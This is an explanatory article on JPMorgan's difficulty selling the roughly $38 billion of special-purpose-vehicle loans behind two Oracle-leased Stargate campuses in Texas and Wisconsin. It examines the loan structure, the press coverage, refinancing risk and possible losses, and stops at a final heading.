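# JPMorgan's difficulty selling the debt behind two Stargate data centers

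## What is Stargate, and who borrows the money for its data centers?

Stargate is a program to build data centers in the United States for OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Its main partners are Oracle, a software and cloud-computing company, and SoftBank, a Japanese investment group. In 2025 JPMorgan Chase led a group of lenders in arranging about $38 billion in loans for two Stargate campuses, one in Texas and one in Wisconsin. Banks usually sell pieces of loans that large to other banks and investors, a process called syndication. In January 2026 Business Insider reported that JPMorgan was finding weaker interest in the pieces. Briefly's *Oracle and OpenAI's data center buildout requires billions in debt* excerpts this claim, which rests on one unnamed source. The source considered the slowdown normal near the end of such a large sale, but acknowledged that lenders had grown wary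 of Oracle.

The episode may therefore have been an ordinary slowdown, or it may have been an early sign that lenders already held about as much Oracle debt, or AI data center debt, as they wanted. Knowing who owes the $38 billion helps in judging which it was. The borrower is not OpenAI, Oracle or Stargate.

### The announcement and the first five sites

OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), dated January 21, describes Stargate as a new company that intended to invest $500 billion over four years, including $100 billion "immediately". Four companies supplied the first equity (owners' money rather than loans): SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm. According to AIwire's *Stargate Project Launches with $500B AI Investment Led by SoftBank and OpenAI* (2025), a reprint of the release, SoftBank was responsible for finances and OpenAI for operations. The partners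 launched the project at the White House with President Trump, and it still appears in some headlines as Trump's project.

The other target is 10 gigawatts of capacity. Developers measure AI data centers by the electricity they can draw, and one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

By September 2025, OpenAI (2025) was using "Stargate" more loosely, as the name of its "overarching AI infrastructure platform", which covers sites with different builders, owners and lenders. The phrase "Stargate debt" is therefore slightly misleading, since it suggests a single borrower.

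On September 23, 2025, OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced five new Stargate sites. Oracle was to develop three of them, in Shackelford County, Texas; Doña Ana County, New Mexico; and a Midwestern location that OpenAI identified a month later as Wisconsin. SoftBank and OpenAI were to develop the other two, in Lordstown, Ohio, and Milam County, Texas. OpenAI said the new sites, the existing campus in Abilene, Texas, and some projects with the cloud company CoreWeave would total nearly 7 gigawatts of capacity and more than $400 billion of investment over three years.

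These are the "first five" in coverage of the JPMorgan loans. *Trump's Huge AI Project Is Running Into a Major Financial Problem* (Wilkins, 2026) describes debt behind two of the first five Stargate data centers, meaning the Texas and Wisconsin campuses. The count leaves out Abilene, the flagship, which was already running when the partners named the five. Fortune's *OpenAI, Oracle, and SoftBank expand Stargate with five new AI data centers* (2025) also separates an expansion at Abilene from the five new complexes. Counting Abilene makes six, and the research group Epoch AI, which includes it, calls Shackelford County the second US Stargate location.

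The two Texas campuses are easy to confuse because they are about 20 kilometers apart and state filings give the Shackelford County one an Abilene postal address. JPMorgan lent money for both, but through separate loans to separate borrowers, and none of the $38 billion is for the Abilene campus.

### From OpenAI's payments to the banks

Three payments connect OpenAI to the lenders. OpenAI pays Oracle for computing, Oracle pays rent for the buildings, and the landlord pays the banks.

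The first payment comes from an agreement of July 2025, under which OpenAI and Oracle would develop up to 4.5 gigawatts of additional capacity. OpenAI valued it at more than $300 billion over five years. The Daily Reporter (2025), a Wisconsin newspaper, cited the Wall Street Journal for the same sum and described the agreement as a contract to buy computing power. OpenAI is therefore buying the use of machines and needs no building of its own. By July 2026 the rating agency S&P estimated that OpenAI accounted for about half of Oracle's $638 billion in remaining performance obligations, which are contracted revenue that Oracle has not yet earned. According to The Next Web's *Oracle faces a $7bn bill to power its Wisconsin AI hub* (2026), S&P warned that if OpenAI could not pay, Oracle might be left with leases on data centers it could not fill.

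The second payment is the rent Oracle pays Vantage Data Centers, a Denver developer, for the two campuses. Vantage's largest North American investors are the asset managers DigitalBridge and Silver Lake.

Vantage Data Centers announced the Texas campus, Frontier, in August 2025. It planned ten buildings on 1,200 acres, with 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, at a cost of more than $25 billion. The Wisconsin campus, Lighthouse, is in Port Washington, north of Milwaukee. Vantage Data Centers (2025) planned four buildings there, with a total capacity of close to a gigawatt, at a cost of more than $15 billion, for completion in 2028.

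Vantage's budgets do not appear to include the chips. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* (2026) estimates the capital cost of Frontier at $53 billion, roughly twice Vantage's figure, and lists Oracle as the owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user. Most of the difference is presumably computing equipment, which Oracle has to pay for separately. Wisconsin also requires a guarantee for the electricity that Lighthouse will use, and Oracle stated in an affidavit that it might have to post more than $7 billion in collateral. It offered about $700 million, with a parent company guaranty for the rest.

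The third payment goes to the banks. In August 2025 JPMorgan and MUFG, a Japanese bank, committed to underwrite the Frontier loan, promising to provide the money themselves whether or not other lenders joined. FStech's *JPMorgan and MUFG to lead $22bn financing for Vantage Data Centers* put the loan at $22 billion and reported that Silver Lake and DigitalBridge would add $3 billion of equity. Together these make up Vantage's $25 billion, with the owners supplying about an eighth. In September, Bloomberg Law's *Banks Ready $38 Billion of Debt for Oracle-Tied Data Centers* (2025) reported from unnamed sources that the same two banks were leading a debt package for both campuses. It put the Texas share at $23 billion, which leaves about $15 billion for Wisconsin.

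The Financial Times reported in November 2025, citing people close to the talks, that Vantage was preparing to use special-purpose vehicles for both loans. A special-purpose vehicle, or SPV, is a company set up to own one project and borrow for it, so that its parent doesn't owe the debt. The Irish Times also ran the article, under the title *OpenAI partners amass $100bn debt pile to fund its ambitions*.

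Public records fit that account, though they do not prove it. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2026) for the fourth Frontier building, a $1.3 billion structure, lists the owner as "Vantage Data Centers TX304, LLC". It also shows that no tenant is providing the building's private funding. The Nevada Governor's Office of Economic Development's *Vantage Data Centers NV12 LLC Board Packet* (2024) shows that Vantage also had a separate company for a site in Storey County. However, the registered owner of a building may not be the borrower, and a single entity could own several such companies.

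Neither Vantage's announcements nor the Financial Times account gives the Stargate company of January 2025 a role in the loans. Press coverage has sometimes been unclear about Oracle's role. The Financial Times article cited a forecast by KeyBanc, an investment bank, that Oracle would have to borrow $100 billion over four years, and added that this would probably include the $38 billion. But under the structure the article describes, the vehicle would borrow from the banks, not Oracle. Oracle would owe rent to the vehicle, and its promise to pay that rent makes the loan possible.

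### Why the borrower is a special-purpose vehicle

Large companies usually borrow in their own name, which a J.P. Morgan guide to AI infrastructure lending calls corporate debt. The company can spend the money on whatever it likes, and the lender relies on the whole business for repayment. Oracle borrowed this way in 2025 when it sold $18 billion in bonds.

In project finance, the lender relies on one project's income for repayment and takes the project's assets as security. Banks size the loan by estimating the rent from the lease and how much debt it can support. J.P. Morgan describes a trade-off in which the borrower gets less flexibility and more complexity, while the lender gets tighter protection. The structure is workable because the vehicle has only one building, one lease and one set of lenders, with no other business whose losses could reduce the rent available for repayment.

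Most such loans are also non-recourse, meaning the lender has a claim on the project but not on the companies that own it. In Abilene, for example, JPMorgan made two construction loans totaling $9.6 billion to a joint vehicle set up by Blue Owl, an investment firm, and Crusoe, a data center developer. Oracle's rent under a 17-year lease is meant to repay the loans. The Financial Times explained that if Oracle failed to pay, JPMorgan would take over the land and the data center but could not pursue Blue Owl or Crusoe for any shortfall.

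Non-recourse borrowing appeals to developers because a project's owners lose only what they invested if it fails. At Frontier, that would be around $3 billion on a $25 billion campus. The arrangement also lets a firm of Vantage's size build two campuses at once, for more than $40 billion in total, which it could hardly do if every loan counted against the whole company.

Lenders accept this because they can take the building and the lease if the borrower defaults, and they prepare for that early. The City of Port Washington's *Development Agreement* (2025) with a Vantage company, dated two months before the public announcement of Lighthouse, already provides for a lender taking over. Vantage may mortgage the site freely and may transfer the agreement to an affiliate without the city's consent, so it could move the agreement into a vehicle. If a lender forecloses and goes on to develop the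 property, the city must meet its own obligations under the agreement, provided that the lender assumes Vantage's in writing. The city's obligations include paying back certain development costs, with 7 percent interest, out of the property taxes that the campus generates.

This arrangement moves the risk that the tenant stops paying from the developer to the lenders. If that happened, the lenders would own a very large, very specialized building and have to find another tenant.

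### How lenders price and grade this debt

Big construction loans normally carry a floating interest rate with two parts. One is the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR), the going rate for overnight cash loans backed by US government debt. It changes daily and affects all SOFR borrowers alike. The other is a fixed margin added to SOFR, which depends on how risky lenders think the particular borrower is.

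Bankers quote loan margins in basis points, each one hundredth of a percentage point. A news report carried by LexisNexis gave the pricing under discussion for the New Mexico Stargate campus as 250 basis points, or 2.5 percentage points, over SOFR for four years. If SOFR were 4 percent, the borrower would pay 6.5 percent. On $38 billion, fully drawn, each basis point adds $3.8 million to annual interest, and half a percentage point adds $190 million.

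Credit ratings are a cruder measure. Agencies such as S&P grade companies, and sometimes individual loans or bonds, on how likely the borrower is to pay what it owes. S&P's scale runs from AAA down through AA, A, BBB, BB, B and several C grades to D, for default. Plus and minus signs mark the steps in between. Moody's, its main rival, uses slightly different symbols, and its A3 matches S&P's A-.

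Debt rated BBB- or higher is investment grade, and anything lower is junk. The difference in risk between neighboring grades may be small, and Oracle argued in its Wisconsin affidavit that companies rated BBB meet their obligations 99.87 percent of the time. But many insurers, pension funds and banks have rules limiting how much junk debt they can own, so a borrower that falls to junk loses a large share of its potential lenders at once. For a vehicle with a single tenant, the tenant's rating matters most because the tenant's rent is the vehicle's only income. Oracle has been rated BBB-, the lowest investment-grade rating, since July 2026.

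### The $100 billion that OpenAI does not owe

The two Vantage loans belong to a wider pattern. In November 2025 the Financial Times added up the borrowing that depended on OpenAI and found that its partners were on course to owe almost $100 billion. Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI's partners are carrying $96 billion in debt*, set out the parts:

- $30 billion that SoftBank, Oracle and CoreWeave had borrowed
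- $28 billion in loans to Blue Owl, Crusoe and similar companies, which rely on OpenAI deals to service them
- $38 billion for the Vantage campuses

The headline on that article overstated what the partners owed at the time. In November 2025 they were "carrying" about $58 billion. The $38 billion was still under negotiation, and the Financial Times expected the banks to complete it within weeks. But the count may also be too low, because it left out money that SoftBank, CoreWeave and others had raised without tying it explicitly to OpenAI. It also mixes different kinds of debt. Oracle must repay its bonds whatever happens to any one campus, whereas lenders to a non-recourse vehicle can recover their money only from the campus.

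OpenAI itself owed very little. It had not drawn on its $4 billion credit line from several banks. But it had committed to buying $1.4 trillion of computing power over eight years, and its expected annualized revenue was $20 billion. The Financial Times quoted an unnamed senior OpenAI executive on the company's approach: "How does [OpenAI] leverage other people's balance sheets?"

The Vantage package was by far the largest item in the count, at two-fifths of the total. The next largest project loan the newspaper described was the $18 billion that a group of mostly Japanese banks had lent Blue Owl for the New Mexico project.

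## What did Business Insider report in January 2026?

Business Insider's headline said Wall Street was "eyeing" Stargate's borrowing "carefully", but the article went further, suggesting that Stargate "may be exhausting the supply of available capital". The evidence that other outlets later repeated was one unnamed person's account of JPMorgan's sale and remarks by two named analysts, none of which supports so strong a claim.

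### The unnamed person's account

The excerpt that Briefly carries attributes five points to a person "familiar with the situation":

- JPMorgan had met "diminished interest" as it sold pieces of the loans.
- Both projects were nevertheless fully financed.
- The sale had been successful overall.
- The drop in new participants had not alarmed bankers, because it came at the tail end of such a large offering.
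- In recent months, banks and institutional investors had grown wary of taking on too much exposure to Oracle, whose credit rating was lower than those of some of its competitors in AI.

In the excerpt, the person says the sale slowed because it was very large and nearly over, not because of the wariness about Oracle. That wariness could still be connected to the slowdown, since the last lenders to join a long sale may be the ones that already have plenty of Oracle exposure or like the loan least. The person's account is therefore consistent with both the ordinary reading of the episode and the worrying one.

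How far to trust the account depends on who gave it. "Familiar with the situation" could describe a JPMorgan banker, a Vantage employee or an investor who had turned the loan down. A banker with parts of the loan still to sell would have a reason to call the sale a success, so a banker's admission that investor interest had fallen would be more believable than the claim of success. An investor hoping for a lower price would have a reason to say the sale was going badly. The five points all come from the same person, so they can't corroborate one another.

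One well-placed source is enough to show that fewer new lenders were joining. But the excerpted account omits the amount sold, the price and the names of any lenders that declined. "Diminished interest" could describe a sale that was 95 percent complete or one that had stalled at half, and "successful overall" is just as vague.

Neither Briefly's excerpt nor Wilkins's retelling in Futurism, a technology news site, includes a comment from JPMorgan, Oracle or OpenAI. When the Financial Times reported on the same loans in May, JPMorgan did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to MT Newswires' *JPMorgan Chase, Other Major Banks Seek to Offload Risks*.

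Companies sometimes dispute such stories, as Blue Owl did when Business Insider later reported that it had been unable to line up financing for a campus in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, that CoreWeave leases. Blue Owl said that the central premise was incorrect, that it had experienced no financing issues on the project, and that its only obligation was to provide about $500 million of short-term funding through March 2026. PFI, a trade publication for project lenders, covers the exchange in *DC deals go short* (2026). The article also mentions the Vantage loans but includes no such denial from JPMorgan, which is at most weak evidence that the bank had nothing to dispute.

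### Shah on banks' limits, Luria on the quality of the debt

The two named analysts raised different problems. Dhaval Shah, a director at S&P Global Infrastructure Ratings, was concerned with how much more the banks could lend. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, doubted that they should have made these loans at all.

Shah told Business Insider that S&P was hearing from market participants that "there may be banks that could be approaching the exposure levels they're comfortable with". Shah worded this cautiously, limiting it to "some cases" and "certain data center projects". Shah does not mention Oracle, JPMorgan or the Vantage campuses in the quotation.

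Even so, it describes a problem that can arise when nobody thinks the loans are bad. A bank may refuse a loan it likes because it has reached its exposure limit, the most it will lend to one borrower, tenant or sector. Similarly, PFI reported in March that some project lenders worried data center deals were so large and frequent that they would fill their entire loan books.

"I am very surprised these loans were even underwritten at the time," Luria said. "The market has indicated this is not investment-grade debt."

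Luria was describing how investors treated the debt, not Oracle's credit rating. Oracle was investment grade in January 2026, but the debt of a vehicle that depends on Oracle's rent can get a lower rating than Oracle itself. In March 2026, for example, the developer Applied Digital sold $2.15 billion of bonds to build a North Dakota data center that an Oracle subsidiary has leased for 15 years. PFI reported that Fitch rated the bonds BB- and Moody's rated them Ba3, the equivalent grade. Both ratings are junk, three steps below the lowest investment grade, even though Fitch thought the rent over the lease would be enough to repay the debt.

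Interest rates also give Luria's view some support. In a note reported by India TV (2026), the investment bank TD Cowen said that lenders had been charging Oracle's data center projects double their earlier rates since September. TD Cowen considered the new rates typical of companies below investment grade.

The Vantage loans are a less clear case. PFI reported their margin as 250 basis points over SOFR, the same as on a one-year loan to Core Scientific, a former bitcoin miner whose revenue had fallen by more than a third in 2025. That comparison reflects poorly on debt that depends on Oracle's rent, but the Vantage loans can run for six years, and lenders normally want a higher margin on longer loans. That they accepted the same margin suggests they thought Vantage's campuses were the safer risk.

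Competition probably explains much of why lenders underwrote the loans. Bloomberg Law reported in September 2025 that banks and private credit firms were competing to underwrite large data center deals. In December, Callanan and Seligson (2025) still reported worries about excessive lending in *AI data center boom sparks fears of glut amid lending frenzy*, but a month later the concern was that there might soon be too little lending.

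### How retellings turned a slowdown into a crisis

Wilkins's version shows how the story changed. The headline referred to "a Major Financial Problem", and Wilkins wrote in the opening that JPMorgan was having trouble finding investors interested in "servicing" the debt. "Servicing" is the wrong word, because it means paying the interest and principal, which is the borrower's job. JPMorgan was looking for investors to take over pieces of the loans.

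Wilkins reported that the two data centers were fully financed, but the article left out the person's view that the sale had succeeded and the remark that the slowdown had not alarmed bankers. Without these, the reader has no reason to think the slowdown might be normal.

Business Insider's source had also said the lenders were nervous about Oracle, whereas Wilkins wrote that they were nervous about putting more money into "the megaproject", meaning Stargate. The difference matters because a bank with too much Oracle exposure could still lend to a campus that SoftBank and OpenAI are developing, as long as Oracle wasn't the tenant.

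A caption in Wilkins's article added that, according to analysts, the financial situation behind Stargate "could soon become unsustainable". Neither Shah nor Luria says this in the remarks that Wilkins quotes. The conclusion seems to come from Wilkins's own argument that S&P was considering cutting Oracle's credit rating to below BBB, that a rating below BBB- would be junk, and that junk status would make further borrowing much more expensive. Wilkins moves too quickly from BBB to junk, because a one-grade cut from BBB leads to BBB-, which is still investment grade and is where Oracle ended up in July.

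Wilkins then noted that Trump had spoken of as many as 20 Stargate data centers, and doubted that the program could proceed without significant revisions if the market was "already reaching its comfortable limit". Shah had said only that some banks might be getting close to their limits.

Further retellings introduced plain errors. Briefly's summary of the article by Wilkins repeats the mistake about servicing and says JPMorgan was "struggling" to find investors. An unsigned stock-market digest, *Oracle Secures 15% Stake in TikTok JV*, attributes the news to "syndication bankers", in the plural, and describes the borrower as a joint venture between Oracle and OpenAI. It also says the banks extended the $38 billion in late January, probably confusing the date of the news with the date of the loans.

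The mistake about the date changes the meaning of the episode. The Financial Times wrote in May 2026 that JPMorgan and MUFG had spent more than six months on the sale, so it must have started by November 2025. A slowdown after two months or more of selling is much easier to accept as normal than buyers losing interest immediately after the banks made the loans in late January, which would have been a bad failure.

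### Three claims that need separate evidence

Much of the confusion comes from treating three claims as one, though any of them could be true without the others: that the two projects lacked money, that the banks were left with more of the loans than they wanted, and that later projects would struggle to borrow.

Nothing in the reporting indicates that the Texas and Wisconsin projects lacked money. The unnamed person said they had funding, and Bloomberg Law had reported in September that several banks had committed to the $23 billion Texas loan. Because banks had underwritten the loans, slow sales were a problem for them before Vantage was affected. "Fully financed" presumably refers only to Vantage's part of the campuses, not to Oracle's computing equipment.

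The claim about the banks is much stronger, although the January article did not establish it. Weak demand leaves underwriters with more of a loan on their own books, but the unnamed person gave no sign that the banks were holding more than they had planned. In March, however, PFI wrote that the $38 billion was "still being syndicated" and that anyone trying to resell such loans was facing "a tough crowd". In April, Benzinga's *Why Oracle's AI Spending Spree Has Wall Street On Edge* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that JPMorgan and other banks had struggled to sell billions of dollars in loans for data centers leased to Oracle, as lenders hit their exposure limits. By May, according to the Financial Times, some banks were looking to sell at a discount. The Journal also relied on unnamed people, but its account makes it hard to believe that January's slowdown was only the usual lull at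 the end of a sale.

Shah's remark bears most directly on whether later projects would struggle, because a bank near its limit can honor its existing commitments and still turn down the next loan. There were already signs of this around Oracle. According to Asianet Newsable, TD Cowen found that some US banks had pulled back from lending to Oracle-linked projects, and that private data center operators leasing to Oracle were struggling to secure financing. India TV added that higher borrowing costs had affected several leases still under negotiation. Both outlets were reporting on the same TD Cowen note, so they count as one source.

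In March, Oracle and OpenAI dropped plans to use an 800-megawatt expansion of the Abilene campus. PFI, citing Bloomberg News, attributed this to financing negotiations and changes in OpenAI's needs, so the decision is only partial evidence of a shortage of lenders. The site remained attractive enough for Meta to consider leasing the expansion.

Bond investors, however, were still willing to finance an Oracle data center in March, while JPMorgan was still looking for lenders to take the Vantage loans. The banks selling Applied Digital's bonds, which also depend on rent from Oracle, first suggested a yield of 7.25 to 7.5 percent, and buyers accepted 6.75 percent.

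## What are the terms of the $38 billion loans, and who loses if the rent stops?

Bloomberg published the main terms of the loans in October 2025, three months before the Business Insider article and also citing unnamed people. As Amodeo reported in *Record US$38b debt sale nears for Oracle-tied data centres*, the $38 billion is two separate senior secured loans, $23.25 billion for Frontier in Texas and $14.75 billion for Lighthouse in Wisconsin. "Senior" means that the lenders are paid before the borrower's other creditors.

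Both loans would run for four years, and the borrower could extend each one twice, by a year at a time. The interest rate would be about 2.5 percentage points over SOFR. The borrower would pay only interest during construction, then start repaying the principal in installments once the data centers were operating. JPMorgan, MUFG and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, and the loan contracts are not public.

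### The owners' share of the cost

The $3 billion of equity from Silver Lake and DigitalBridge appears to be for the Texas campus alone. FStech and Capital Brief's *JP Morgan and MUFG to lead US$22b data centre financing deal* both link it to that campus, in Shackelford County, and the equity plus the original $22 billion loan matches the campus's announced cost.

On those figures, debt pays for 88 percent of Frontier. The loan then grew by $1.25 billion between August and October 2025. If the budget grew by the same amount, the owners still put in $3 billion and debt covers about 89 percent. If the budget stayed at $25 billion, the owners put in only $1.75 billion and debt covers 93 percent. A larger budget is more likely, because Vantage had announced a cost of "more than" $25 billion.

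The amount of equity in the Wisconsin campus is not public. The Next Web puts the cost of Lighthouse at roughly $15 billion, which would leave the owners paying $250 million on top of the $14.75 billion loan. Lenders are unlikely to have accepted so little equity, so the cost is probably higher. If debt pays for 88 percent of Lighthouse as well, the campus costs about $16.8 billion, of which $2 billion is equity.

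The equity takes the first losses. If Frontier turned out to be worth 12 percent less than it cost, the owners would lose everything they had put in. The lenders would lose money only if the value fell further.

### What the borrower pays each year

A construction loan is normally a delayed-draw term loan, in which the lenders commit the full amount at the start and the borrower draws it in stages as bills from builders and suppliers arrive. The borrower pays interest only on what it has drawn, and usually a small fee on the rest. But a bank that has promised $1 billion must count the full amount against its exposure limit, even while most of it is undrawn and earns very little.

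Interest therefore starts low and rises as construction proceeds. The interest figures below assume that both loans are fully drawn and that SOFR is 4.02 percent, the rate on December 1, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *SOFR at 4.02%; January 2027 Hike Priced at 59.5%* (2026).

| | Frontier (Texas) | Lighthouse (Wisconsin) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan | $23.25 billion | $14.75 billion | $38 billion |
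| Margin of 2.5 points, per year | $581 million | $369 million | $950 million |
| Total interest at 6.52 percent, per year | $1.52 billion | $0.96 billion | $2.48 billion |

These sums exclude a 1 percent fee that came later, and they would change with SOFR. In *Fed Standing Repo Usage Hits Highest Since December 2025*, Cloud Y (2026) attributed the rate's rise above 4 percent at the end of November partly to a Treasury settlement, which temporarily strains the market for overnight cash. But traders saw about a 60 percent chance that the Federal Reserve would raise its own rate in January 2027, and a quarter-point increase in SOFR would add $95 million a year. Borrowers often buy protection against such increases, but whether Vantage has done so is not public.

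### Why the loans have to be refinanced

The length of Oracle's leases at the two campuses is not public either, but they almost certainly run much longer than six years. In a securities filing that TechRadar quotes, Oracle disclosed that at the end of November 2025 it had $248 billion of lease commitments that had not yet begun. Nearly all were for data centers and cloud capacity, with terms of 15 to 19 years. They presumably include the Vantage leases.

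The loans will come due long before that much rent has arrived. Their four-year term runs from late 2025 to late 2029, or to late 2031 with both extensions. Vantage planned to finish the last buildings on both campuses in 2028, so even with the extensions, the lenders would see about three years of full rent before the loans come due.

Three years of payments would repay only a small part of the debt. As a rough calculation, suppose the borrower repaid the $38 billion in equal annual payments over 15 years, at 6.52 percent interest. Each payment would be about $4.05 billion, and more than half of each early payment would be interest. After three years the borrower would still owe about $33 billion, or 87 percent of the loans. Vantage's real repayment schedule is not public, and payments on buildings that open early will start sooner, but no realistic schedule would repay a debt this large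 in three years.

New lenders therefore have to repay the old ones. The law firm Clifford Chance, which worked on the financing of another Oracle campus, in Michigan, describes the usual sequence in *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026). A bank loan pays for construction, and once the building is finished and earning rent, the developer sells rated bonds to repay the bank. The tenant's credit and any guarantee of the rent limit how high those bonds can be rated.

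The banks are therefore relying on Oracle's rent until some date between 2029 and 2031, and on its credit standing at that date. One more downgrade by S&P would cut Oracle's rating to junk. In the summer of 2026, the S&P analyst Andrew Chang expected Oracle's debt to peak at 4.4 times its annual earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization over the next two fiscal years. He said S&P could downgrade Oracle again if the ratio stayed above 4.5, Ranganathan reported for Reuters.

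A weaker Oracle could cost the lenders money even if it never missed a rent payment. In the example above, the campuses can put $4.05 billion a year toward debt payments for the 12 years left on a 15-year lease. That supports the $33 billion still owed at an interest rate of 6.52 percent, but only $31.3 billion at 7.5 percent, the rate on the Michigan bonds. At 10 percent, about what Applied Digital had to pay on a data center bond in November 2025, it supports $27.6 billion, leaving a gap of more than $5 billion. The owners could fill the gap with new equity, or the lenders could extend the loans again and hope that rates fall. Otherwise the borrower would default.

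Some Oracle landlords have avoided this refinancing risk. The Next Web's *Oracle needed the world’s biggest bond fund* describes the Michigan bonds as running for 19.5 years, with six years of interest only and 13 years of amortization, so the rent can repay them without a second debt sale. The Vantage lenders are committed for less time, which banks generally prefer, but they cannot know who will replace them. They will also face competition for refinancing, since White & Case's *Debt markets evolve as data center boom builds* predicted that lenders would spend 2026 preparing for a round of data center refinancings and lease renewals.

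### The lease terms that are not public

Who would lose money if the rent stopped depends heavily on Oracle's leases with Vantage, which are private. The closest guide is a summary of Oracle's leases at the Michigan campus, also part of Stargate, which the rating agency KBRA wrote when it rated $14 billion of bonds. According to KBRA (2026), an Oracle subsidiary is the tenant and Oracle Corporation guarantees the rent. The leases are triple-net, meaning the tenant pays taxes, insurance and maintenance as well as rent. Rent starts on a fixed date, and Oracle has no right to end the leases on the grounds that the buildings are late.

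Several terms of the Vantage leases would decide how well the Texas and Wisconsin lenders came out of a default:

- Whether Oracle Corporation guarantees the rent. If only a subsidiary signed, without a guarantee, the claim for unpaid rent might stop at the subsidiary.
- Whether rent starts on a fixed date or when Vantage finishes each building.
- What allows Oracle to cancel. Clifford Chance recommends limiting this to serious failures by the landlord or prolonged force majeure (events outside the landlord's control), and then only for the part of the campus affected.
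- Whether the lease survives foreclosure, so that Oracle would have to go on paying rent to the lenders as its new landlord.
- How much the rent is, and how far it exceeds the loan payments.

KBRA expected the Michigan project's income to average 1.14 times its debt payments. That margin is thin, since income 13 percent below forecast would not cover the payments. It is workable only because a triple-net lease makes the income so predictable.

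Vantage may not have obtained the same terms. Deep News' *Credit Ratings for AI Data Center Bonds Show Stark Divergence*, a digest of Bloomberg reporting, presents the fixed start date in Michigan as unusual. It quotes Anubhav Arora, a senior director at Fitch, warning investors who look only at a guarantor's name that "rent doesn't start until the project is complete." Still, the banks that underwrote the Vantage loans have presumably read the leases, and they seem unlikely to have lent nearly nine-tenths of the cost of a campus without a guarantee from Oracle itself.

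### If OpenAI stops paying Oracle

If OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle would take the first loss. It would still owe Vantage the rent, assuming the lease doesn't depend on OpenAI's payments. S&P's warning that Oracle could be left with data centers it couldn't fill only makes sense on that assumption. As long as Oracle paid, the banks would receive everything they were owed.

Oracle could try to sell the computing power to other customers. It also reported in 2026 that customers had prepaid for or supplied $75 billion of the hardware in its large AI contracts, which reduces how much it could lose on equipment. That helps less with the buildings, because Oracle owes rent on them no matter who owns the machines inside.

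The rent on the two Vantage campuses is a small part of what Oracle would owe if OpenAI stopped paying. If the campuses earn 1.14 times the debt payments in the earlier example, Oracle's rent for both is about $4.6 billion a year, whereas OpenAI's contract is worth an average of $60 billion a year. OpenAI would presumably stop paying for all of its Oracle sites at once, and Oracle's $248 billion of lease commitments come to between $13 billion and $17 billion a year if spread evenly over 15 to 19 years. Oracle would owe this on top of its ordinary debts, which already included $100 billion of long-term borrowing in November 2025, up from $85 billion six months earlier.

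Oracle's shareholders would bear most of the initial losses. The Vantage lenders would still be paid, but their loan would be worth less because Oracle, the tenant, would have lost its largest customer and the loan would be harder to refinance.

### If Oracle stops paying rent

If the rent stopped, the vehicle that owns a campus could make its loan payments only from money already set aside. PFI reported that Applied Digital's bonds for its Oracle-leased campus in North Dakota came with a reserve covering six months of debt payments. A six-month reserve on the Vantage loans would need about $1.24 billion to cover interest alone. It is not publicly known whether the loans have one.

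After that, if the loans are non-recourse, the owners could either pay the lenders with their own money while Vantage looked for a new tenant or give up the campus and their equity. They would probably keep paying only if they thought the campus was worth more than the debt.

If the owners gave up the project, the lenders would foreclose. Details of the collateral for the Vantage loans are not public, but the North Dakota bonds show what lenders to such a project usually get. According to The Energy Mag's *Applied Digital Targets $2.15B Bond Sale for North Dakota AI Data Center* (2026), the bondholders have first claim on nearly all the project's assets and on the parent's shares in the borrower. By taking the shares, lenders can acquire the whole company, including its permits and power contracts, without transferring each asset separately.

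At Frontier, this would give the lenders the land and up to 3.7 million square feet of buildings, but not Oracle's chips. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb says such developers supply a "powered shell", and tenants bring their own servers and processors. That equipment would cost a new tenant around $28 billion, more than the campus itself, judging by the gap between Epoch AI's estimate for Frontier and Vantage's budget.

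The lenders would also have a claim against Oracle for the rent. But if Oracle went bankrupt, it could cancel the leases, and US bankruptcy law would limit the landlord's claim for future rent to roughly two years' worth on a lease with 15 years left. The landlord would also have to share whatever money was available with Oracle's other unsecured creditors.

Most of the recovery would therefore have to come from another tenant. Rents at two other data centers give some idea of what that tenant might pay. At a Vantage campus near Phoenix, one tenant's leases began at $89 per kilowatt a month, rising 1.75 percent a year. According to Bisnow's *Vantage Lands $735M Loan To Refinance New Phoenix Campus*, Fitch considered that 18.6 percent below market, which implies a market rent of about $110. The Energy Mag's *Applied Digital Inks $7.5B Lease for 300 MW at Polaris Forge 3* describes a 15-year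 lease worth $7.5 billion, or about $139 per kilowatt a month.

For Frontier's 1.4 gigawatts, those rates would bring in about $1.85 billion and $2.33 billion a year. Both would cover the annual interest of $1.52 billion, but neither would quite repay the principal over 15 years. Discounted at the loan's interest rate, the future rent is worth about $19 billion today on the Phoenix figure, including the annual increases, and about $22 billion on the higher one. Lenders owed $23.25 billion would therefore recover between 83 and 94 cents on the dollar.

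That estimate is generous because it assumes that a tenant takes the entire campus immediately and pays the running costs, and that all 1.4 gigawatts is available for its computers, with none needed for cooling. More importantly, both rents come from a period of strong demand. The most likely reason for Oracle to default is that OpenAI or the AI business generally is in trouble, and Oracle's other campuses would need tenants at the same time. Every 10 percent off the rent would cost the Texas lenders about another $2 billion. Meta's interest in the Abilene expansion that Oracle and OpenAI dropped is encouraging, but it dates from March 2026, when large technology companies were still competing for space.

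Wisconsin's rules for very large electricity customers also require a data center rated below A- by S&P or A3 by Moody's to post collateral before it can take power, Latitude Media reports. Oracle estimated that the letter of credit it might need would cost more than $100 million a year. Microsoft or Alphabet could avoid that expense, but many of the smaller cloud companies that rent AI data centers could not, so the rule makes Lighthouse less attractive to the tenants most likely to need leased space.

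Because the loans are separate, lenders to one campus would not automatically have a claim on the other. The separation gives them little protection if Oracle stops paying, because Oracle is the tenant at both. Within each loan, lenders of equal rank would share the loss in proportion to their holdings. Wells Fargo, BNP Paribas, Goldman Sachs, Sumitomo Mitsui and Société Générale had taken portions alongside JPMorgan and MUFG by October 2025, according to Bloomberg, and other banks and institutional investors had joined in a second round.

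### If the buildings are late

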